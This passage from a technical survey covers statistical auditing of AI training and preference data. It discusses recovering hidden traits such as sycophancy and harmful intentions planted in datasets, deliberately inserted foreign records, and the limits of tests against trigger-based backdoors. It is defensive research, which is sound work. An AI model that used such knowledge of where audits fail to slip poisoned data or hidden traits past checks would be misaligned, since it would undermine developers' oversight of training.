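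SALVE sometimes named the animal even when ordinary training on the data barely changed a model, as happened with two Llama models. A hit therefore shows that the data contain a trace of the trait, but not that a particular training run will transmit it. A different run still might, because small changes to the training method made the same Llama models pick up the preference.

### Results on preference data

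For the preference experiments, Hu and colleagues used the selection method of Aden-Ali and colleagues to pick two subsets of Tulu 2.5, a large public preference dataset. One subset promoted sycophancy and the other promoted harmful intentions towards people. Training on each subset had the intended effect on all five models. The researchers then ran SALVE three times with each model on each subset, and on a random subset as a control.

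To score a recovered instruction, one AI model read it and predicted five ways that training might have changed behaviour, and a second model checked whether any prediction matched the real trait. The score is the share of ten attempts that produced a match. The average was 0.65 for sycophancy and 0.75 for harmful intentions. Choosing among complete instructions gave only 0.46 and 0.44, so the sentence search did help here.

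Some successful instructions were easy to read, such as one recovered from the sycophancy data that included "100% never say no. 100% always say yes." But about a third of the sycophancy runs scored close to zero, and the instruction from one of them contained a film recommendation for the user. Scores also varied widely by model, averaging 1.00 on the sycophancy subset with OLMo-3-7B and 0.30 with Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly every model produced a high score in at least one of its three runs, so an auditor should repeat the search and use more than one model.

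All but one of the control runs scored zero for both traits. The exception returned an empty instruction but scored 0.4 for sycophancy, because the AI model included sycophancy among its five guesses in four of ten attempts. An auditor should therefore check how often the model guesses a common trait from an empty instruction before treating a match as evidence.

Fifteen control runs are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 15 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The scoring depended on knowing the answer, but a real auditor would have five predictions for each instruction and would need further tests to tell which was right.

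SALVE was much less reliable when the bias didn't come from a written instruction. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues made a model prefer an animal by altering its internal activity while it wrote number sequences. SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In roughly a third of all runs, the search found an instruction that named the animal but rejected it because another fitted the data better. A short text can describe only a dataset's strongest effects. In ordinary preference data, these may be the helpfulness and tone the developer wanted, so the text may omit a weaker, unwanted trait. The researchers tested the method only on data built to carry a trait, so it remains unknown whether SALVE would have found the sycophancy in Olmo 3's data.

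### SALVE and the two-sample test

A two-sample test compares a dataset with a reference, whereas SALVE searches for the instruction that best explains a single dataset. This difference matters most when the auditor has no clean reference. If the same biased AI judge labelled both the dataset and the reference, their distributions could be identical, and the test would correctly find no difference. SALVE could still find the bias because it compares the data with a model's normal behaviour.

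However, SALVE needs a suitable model whose internal calculations the auditor can inspect. For number sequences, that usually means a model closely related to the one that generated them. In experiments reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, animal preferences didn't reliably pass between models with different starting points, which suggests that the patterns are specific to a model. The selected preference subsets affected several unrelated models, so the choice of model is less restricted for them.

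SALVE suggests what a model might learn from the data, but it lacks the known false-alarm rate of a two-sample test. An auditor could combine the two methods by using SALVE's instruction to design a new feature for the classifier, then testing that feature on records that SALVE hasn't used. In the example of the top 3%, a feature that closely tracked the hidden score would reveal the difference with a few dozen records. This combination is a proposal, and it still requires a reference dataset.

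*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes STIFLE, a method for auditors who have several datasets from the same model. It fine-tunes a separate copy of one model on each dataset and compares how the weights change. A hidden trait should produce nearly the same change every time, while the changes from learning skills should vary with the task, so STIFLE looks for the change that is most consistent across datasets. In tests with animal preferences, it recovered the trait without the trait being specified in advance, and removing that change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. But STIFLE returns a change even when there is no hidden trait, so the auditor has to amplify that change in a model and check whether the model's behaviour shifts.

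## Two audit tests and the decision to accept or reject a dataset

Methods such as SALVE give an auditor leads to follow, but a gate (a check that every dataset must pass before training) has to end in a decision to accept or reject the dataset. Two papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025 present tests for decisions about language models. One checks whether a company serves the model it advertises, and the other checks whether a model's behaviour has changed. Neither team designed its test for preference data, but both had to decide how large a difference to accept and how to keep false alarms rare.

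### Checking which model a company serves

Many developers rent access to open models, such as Meta's Llama, from hosting companies. A host can cut costs by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. The host can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. Both change the model's output, possibly without the customer's knowledge.

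Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a host's responses with responses from the weights that Meta published. They use maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel measure described earlier. Their kernel takes two responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here L is the maximum length. The test statistic adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sources. Suppose two responses from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 10. The statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. The statistic should be close to zero if the host serves the reference model. To find the threshold, the auditor can repeatedly draw both samples from the reference model, or shuffle the source tags,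 recomputing the statistic each time.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts to continue Wikipedia passages. With an average of ten responses per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Its power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Hosts often return text without the tokens, so the researchers also compared responses character by character. This version of the test detected every swap to a model outside the Llama family. It detected a watermark on Llama 3.1 8B only 32% of the time and 8-bit quantization 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

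In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one model. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers considered both 32-bit and 16-bit weights acceptable, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. A null hypothesis that allows several distributions is called composite. Requiring both failures keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level, because an endpoint that matches one reference can fail that comparison only by chance. An audit of preference data could similarly accept a batch that matches any of several approved datasets.

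*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case for a composite null, because honest hosts run the same model in many legitimate ways. The paper's test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest endpoints checked.

A failed test doesn't establish that a model is worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two versions of a model explained about 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy. Some pairs were far apart but equally accurate because both versions failed nearly every task, in different ways.

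The kernel also does not take a preference label as input, and it needs several responses to each prompt from both sources, which few preference datasets contain. It could be more useful for monitoring an AI judge. A team that buys labels from a hosted model could send it the same pairs every week and test whether its written verdicts have changed. This is a proposal, but the risk is real, because if the host changes the judge halfway through a dataset, the labelling rule changes too.

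### Betting against an unchanged model

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with an earlier version of itself. Both versions answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The test is sequential, so the auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

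The method treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the model has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, learns to give the old model's scores higher values than the new model's. If b is the old model's score on the next prompt and b′ the new model's, the wealth becomes

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\varphi_{t-1}(b_t)-\varphi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

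The auditor rejects the null hypothesis once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the model hasn't changed, no betting strategy increases the wealth on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks.

The null hypothesis is that the two distributions of scores are at most ε apart, where ε is the tolerance. Dividing by e^ε cancels any profit the gambler makes from differences that small. Suppose the network gains 0.1 on every prompt, so that each prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.1/e^ε. With no tolerance, the wealth passes 20 after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, it takes 67 prompts, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the wealth shrinks. Real gains vary from prompt to prompt, so real tests take longer.

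The distance between the score distributions is the largest average gain that any network of the chosen type could achieve. Because the network's outputs must stay between −1/2 and 1/2, this distance can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

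They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, which made its answers more toxic. For a strict audit, they set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance they measured when they changed only the model's sampling settings. The test flagged all five fine-tuned models every time. As they raised the tolerance towards a model's actual distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as it should. For one model, 3 of 24 tests still rejected at tolerances above its estimated distance. If the true rejection rate were 5%, three or more rejections would occur about 12% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence of a fault.

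The second application was translation from English into Spanish and French. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to about 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with plain prompts and Llama 3 with prompts that include examples. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. The test found a difference in nearly all 32 runs after 100 samples. Aya translated better, with an average score of 0.297 compared with Llama 3's 0.168, so a rule that rejected every detected change would have rejected an improvement.

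An auditor could adapt the method by repeatedly drawing one record from an approved dataset and one from a new batch, and scoring each for a property such as whether the longer response won. The test would then detect only differences in that property. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that appears only with a particular trigger.

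### Why "identical" is the wrong standard

Suppose an auditor compares a new batch with an approved dataset on 100,000 held-out records, and the classifier is right 50.5% of the time. Under random guessing, accuracy would have a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, so the result is more than three standard deviations above 50%, with a p-value below 0.001. Yet the accuracy suggests a total variation distance of only about 0.01. A rule that requires identical distributions would reject the batch despite this small difference, as Friedman's warning about large samples implies.

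*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes this as a well-known problem with testing for identity. Engineers who monitor data pipelines have run into it in practice. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report that, in earlier work, comparing each new portion of data with a sample of past data produced too many false alerts.

The alternative is to test against a tolerance. Say the auditor agrees in advance to accept a classifier accuracy of up to 51%. The null hypothesis is then that the true accuracy is at most 51%, and the auditor rejects it only if the observed accuracy is too high for 51% to explain. With 100,000 held-out records, the threshold is

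$$0.51+1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.51\times0.49}{100{,}000}}\approx 0.5126$$

The batch at 50.5% is no longer rejected. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses the same binomial calculation to test whether a probability lies within a chosen distance of one half. It sets the threshold at the edge of the tolerated range, because that is where a false alarm is most likely.

The auditor can't find this threshold by shuffling source tags, because shuffling simulates two identical datasets, while the new null hypothesis allows them to differ (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*). In this example, shuffling would put the threshold near 50.26% and bring back the false alarms that the tolerance was meant to prevent.

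### "Not rejected" and "shown to be close"

Zhou and colleagues say that a dataset that isn't rejected should be read as "within tolerance". Liu and Gandy's argument implies that this is too generous, because the test may have lacked power. With 200 held-out records and the same 51% tolerance, the rejection threshold is 56.8%, so a dataset on which the classifier's true accuracy is 55% would pass about 70% of the time. Accepting every dataset that isn't rejected therefore favours suppliers who send few records.

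To show that two datasets are close, the auditor has to reverse the null hypothesis. In Liu and Gandy's tests, the null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least the agreed margin, and the auditor rejects it only if the data make it implausible. Statisticians call this equivalence testing. Drug regulators face the same task when a company wants to show that a cheaper drug works like an existing one.

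For classifier accuracy, the reversed null hypothesis is that the true accuracy is 51% or more. With 100,000 records, an auditor can reject it if the observed accuracy is below 50.74%. The two tests together give three outcomes:

| Observed accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 51.26% | The classifier's accuracy exceeds the tolerance |
| From 50.74% to 51.26% | Undecided |
| Below 50.74% | The classifier's accuracy is within the tolerance |

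The batch at 50.5% passes even the stricter test. With 200 records, the undecided range would run from 45.2% to 56.8% and cover almost every result a matching dataset could produce.

Showing closeness takes about as many records as showing a difference. If two datasets are identical, an auditor needs about 15,500 held-out records for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is below 51%. Distinguishing an accuracy of 51% from 50% takes the same number. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind, that the smallest gaps the two types of test can resolve are the same up to constant factors. The number of records needed to show closeness rises quickly as the true accuracy approaches the 51% tolerance, reaching about 62,000 at a true accuracy of 50.5%.

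As with any passed test, the result applies only to the classifier that the auditor used. Liu and Gandy avoid a trained classifier by using a kernel distance, but the choice of kernel then determines which differences count as small. In their experiments, the version of their test based on a normal approximation produced too many false findings of equivalence when the margin was small. A version based on resampling the data controlled that error but had less power.

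### Choosing the tolerance

Liu and Gandy propose setting the margin to the smallest value that gives the test a chosen power. Applied to accuracy with 80% power, this rule would set the tolerance at 55% for an auditor with 616 held-out records and at 51% for one with 15,500. The rule is unsuitable for deciding whether to accept a dataset, because the harm from a mismatch doesn't shrink when the auditor has fewer records.

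Zhou and colleagues suggest taking the tolerance from a pair of datasets already known to be close enough, such as two image collections where a model trained on the first works well on the second. Richter and colleagues similarly used a change of sampling settings or prompts as the yardstick. For preference data, the reference pair could be two earlier batches that a team combined without measurable loss.

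The comparison is fair only if the auditor uses the same method for both pairs. A tolerance set using word counts and 5,000 records doesn't apply to a test that uses a fine-tuned language model and 50,000 records. Zhou and colleagues keep their kernel fixed for the same reason.

A reference pair also shows only that one difference of a given size was harmless. The transfer results for reward models showed that another difference of the same size can do damage. Plotting classifier accuracy against transfer loss, as proposed earlier, would give a firmer basis for setting the tolerance.

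### Twenty batches and one false alarm

Suppose a team tests whether 20 batches each have the same distribution as the approved data, and all of them do. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that every batch passes is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the team has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

With the Bonferroni correction, the team tests each batch at 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Detecting an accuracy of 55% with 80% power then takes about 1,330 held-out records per batch instead of 616. Gao and colleagues used the correction when they combined results from three sets of prompts for each endpoint.

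A simple alternative is to retest any batch that fails at the 5% level, using new records, and reject it only if it fails again. A matching batch fails both tests 0.25% of the time, so the chance of a false rejection among 20 batches is again about 5%. But if each test has 80% power, a mismatched batch fails both only 64% of the time. The second test needs new records because shuffling and splitting the old ones again would partly reproduce any chance difference that caused the first failure.

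When batches arrive gradually, an auditor might run the test after every 1,000 records and stop at the first rejection. If the dataset matches and the auditor tests it ten times, each at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 17%. The betting test keeps that chance at or below 5% no matter when the auditor stops.

A betting test still needs a correction when it is run on separate batches. If 20 gamblers each bet on a different batch, any of them could raise a false alarm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each would have to reach a wealth of 400 instead of 20. This takes about twice as many records, because wealth grows by multiplication and 400 is 20 squared.

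If the team keeps testing new batches indefinitely, it can't divide the 5% false-alarm allowance by the final number of batches. It can assign half of the allowance to the first year and half of what remains to each year after that, but later tests will need more and more records. It may be more workable to accept an occasional false alarm and respond to each alarm first with a recheck that takes little effort.

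### One foreign record in a hundred

A tolerance suits small differences spread across a dataset. It can also hide a few records that don't belong there at all. Let P be the approved distribution and F the distribution of foreign records, such as labels from a faulty judge or pairs that someone inserted deliberately. If a share c of a new batch is foreign, the batch has the distribution

$$Q=(1-c)P+cF$$

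The total variation distance between P and Q is c times the distance between P and F, so it can't exceed c. No classifier can therefore be more than 1/2 + c/2 accurate, even if it recognizes every foreign record at a glance. The power formula gives the number of records that an accuracy test needs in this best case:

| Foreign share of the batch | Highest possible accuracy | Held-out records needed |
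|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | about 616 |
| 1% | 50.5% | about 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | about 6.2 million |

The 50.5% accuracy in the earlier example could therefore come from a slight, harmless difference across the whole batch, or from 1% of the records being completely foreign. An audit with a tolerance of 51% would accept the batch in either case, and would also accept one with 2% completely foreign records.

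Auditors of hosted models face the same difficulty when a dishonest host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that this makes detection considerably harder. Mei and colleagues' test detects a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, about the number in the first row above.

### Counting only the distinctive records

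As with the refusal pairs earlier, an auditor can need far fewer records by counting only the relevant ones, in this case those that a classifier flags as foreign. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy give the general rule in a lemma in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*. Let S be the set of records that a classifier flags, p(S) the share flagged in one distribution and q(S) the share in the other. The number of test records needed from each source, n, is at most

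$$n= c_0\,\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\text{sep}}\left(1+\frac{\tau}{\text{sep}}\right)$$

Here sep is the gap between p(S) and q(S), δ is the allowed error rate, and c₀ is a constant whose value the paper doesn't specify. The quantity τ is an upper limit on the smaller of p(S)(1 − p(S)) and q(S)(1 − q(S)), which measures how much the flagged count varies by chance.

An ordinary classifier flags about half of all records, so τ is close to 1/4 and the number of records needed grows with 1/sep². If the classifier flags almost nothing in the approved data, τ is close to zero and the number needed grows only with 1/sep. At a separation of 0.001, 1/sep² is a million and 1/sep is a thousand, before the other factors are included.

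The lemma gives no exact sample size because its constant is unspecified, but the size can be calculated directly for a simple case. Suppose 0.1% of a new batch is foreign, and the classifier flags every foreign record and nothing else. The auditor draws equal numbers of held-out records from both sources. If the sources were identical, each flagged record would be equally likely to come from either one. The probability that five flagged records all came from the new batch would be 1/32, or 3.1%, which is low enough to reject at the 5% level. With 6,700 records from the new batch, the auditor expects 6.7 flagged records and has an 80% chance of finding at least five. The test therefore needs about 6,700 records from each source, or 13,400 in total, instead of 6.2 million.

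False positives quickly reduce this advantage. If the classifier also flags one ordinary record in 1,000, the auditor needs about 18,500 records from each source, and if it flags one in 100, the auditor needs about 130,000.

The harder requirement is that the classifier has already learned what to flag. A training set with 6,700 records from the new batch contains only about seven foreign ones, which may be too few to learn from unless they share something obvious. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy also point out that standard training optimizes for accuracy, which isn't the same as power in the later test. An auditor looking for rare contamination should choose the classifier that best separates a small flagged set. It also helps to know from an earlier incident what the contamination looks like.

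### Mismatched data in membership-inference research

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers test an attack on texts that were in the data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members). If the two groups also differ in some other way, the attack can appear to work by detecting that difference. Classifiers without access to the language model have already exposed this serious flaw in membership inference research.

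In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated members from non-members in eight such test sets, using simple rules and word-based classifiers that had no access to the model. These methods outperformed the best published attack on all eight. The table shows results for five of the sets, some as AUROCs and others as the share of members found when a fixed share of non-members is wrongly flagged.

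| Test set | Measure | Best attack on the model | Classifier without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false flags | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false flags | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false flags | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Dates explained much of the success on WikiMIA, whose members date from before 2017 and non-members from after 2022. *SoK* (2024), a review of the same field, found that the most useful words for its own classifier were mostly years. The books in the Gutenberg set were matched by publication year, but the website had changed the format of its prefaces, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html".

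The LAION-MI set shows why an average match isn't enough. Its makers trained a classifier on image captions and kept a subset in which members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues then looked for rare characters. They found one in 0.60% of the members' captions and a special type of space in 0.30%, but virtually none of the non-members' captions contained either. The non-members' captions had passed through a translation program that never produces the special space. By the calculation above, an auditor could detect the mismatch by counting the first character alone in about 1,100 captions from each group.

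Das and colleagues ranked short sequences of words or characters by how much more often each occurred in members than in non-members, picked the best ones on part of the data and tested them on the rest. An auditor could also build a flagging classifier this way, by running the same search on a new batch of preference data after the batch passes the main test.

Related records can raise a classifier's score when they appear in both the training and test data. On BookMIA, the AUROC fell from 91.4% to 80.3% when no author appeared in both. Some of the original score therefore came from recognizing authors or their characters, but a clear difference between the groups remained.

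The classifier results were decisive in this experiment because any difference that an attack could exploit undermined it. The two datasets had to be identically distributed, and the remedy was to split one dataset at random and apply the same filters to both parts. A developer who buys new preference data usually wants it to differ from the old data in some respects, so a classifier's ability to tell them apart would be much weaker grounds for rejecting the new data.

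Even a barely detectable mismatch can matter when a later step is sensitive to it. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) studied a method for testing whether a company trained a model on an author's work. The method compares the model's outputs on the suspect texts with its outputs on unpublished texts by the same author. The researchers divided one blogger's posts at random and fine-tuned a model on some of them. A classifier could barely separate two sets of posts that the model had never seen, with AUROCs between 52.0% and 58.6%. The method still produced p-values of 0.002 or less, falsely indicating that the model had been trained on one of the sets.

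Zhao and colleagues took several passages from each post, and the classifier's score was generally higher when they took more. The false accusations may therefore come partly from treating related passages as independent, which is the same mistake as ignoring shared prompts in preference data. To avoid these false accusations, they trained one classifier on the text alone and another on the text plus the model's reactions, and counted only the second classifier's improvement over the first as evidence. This resembles adding the labels back to a preference classifier to see what they contribute.

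### From a test result to a decision

The accept-or-reject rule needs a default for undecided results. If the team accepts undecided batches, a batch is more likely to get through when the sample is small or the classifier is weak. If the team rejects them, it may lose good data that it hasn't yet tested enough. Holding them until more records arrive avoids both problems, as long as the team can wait.

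The proposal in the table below combines the tests in this section with the earlier checks. It assumes the team fixed its tolerance, false-alarm rate and sample size before looking at the results.

| Result | What it justifies | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The datasets aren't identical, but nobody has tested against a tolerance | No decision yet | Estimate the distance and test it against the tolerance |
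| Accuracy is neither shown to exceed the tolerance nor shown to be within it | Holding the batch | Collect more records, or use a stronger classifier with a tolerance set for it |
| Accuracy exceeds the tolerance until the auditor removes surface features | Cleaning or matching the batch, but not discarding it | Rerun the test, and check whether the chosen responses have more of any removed feature |
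| Accuracy exceeds the tolerance after cleaning, but the judges agree on shared pairs | Treating the prompts or responses as different | Decide whether the new material is wanted, and consider reweighting if it isn't |
| The judges' labels differ on shared pairs by more than the tolerance | Keeping the batch out of the main mixture for now | Find which preferences differ, then train reward models with and without the batch and test them on trusted labels |
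| Accuracy is shown to be within the tolerance | Accepting the batch with respect to differences this classifier can find | Search for rare distinctive records and test the trained model for hidden traits |
| A small flagged set occurs almost only in the new batch | Removing those records and holding the rest | Read the flagged records, trace their source and search for related ones |
| One batch among many fails at an uncorrected 5% level | A recheck | Repeat the test on new records, or apply a corrected threshold |
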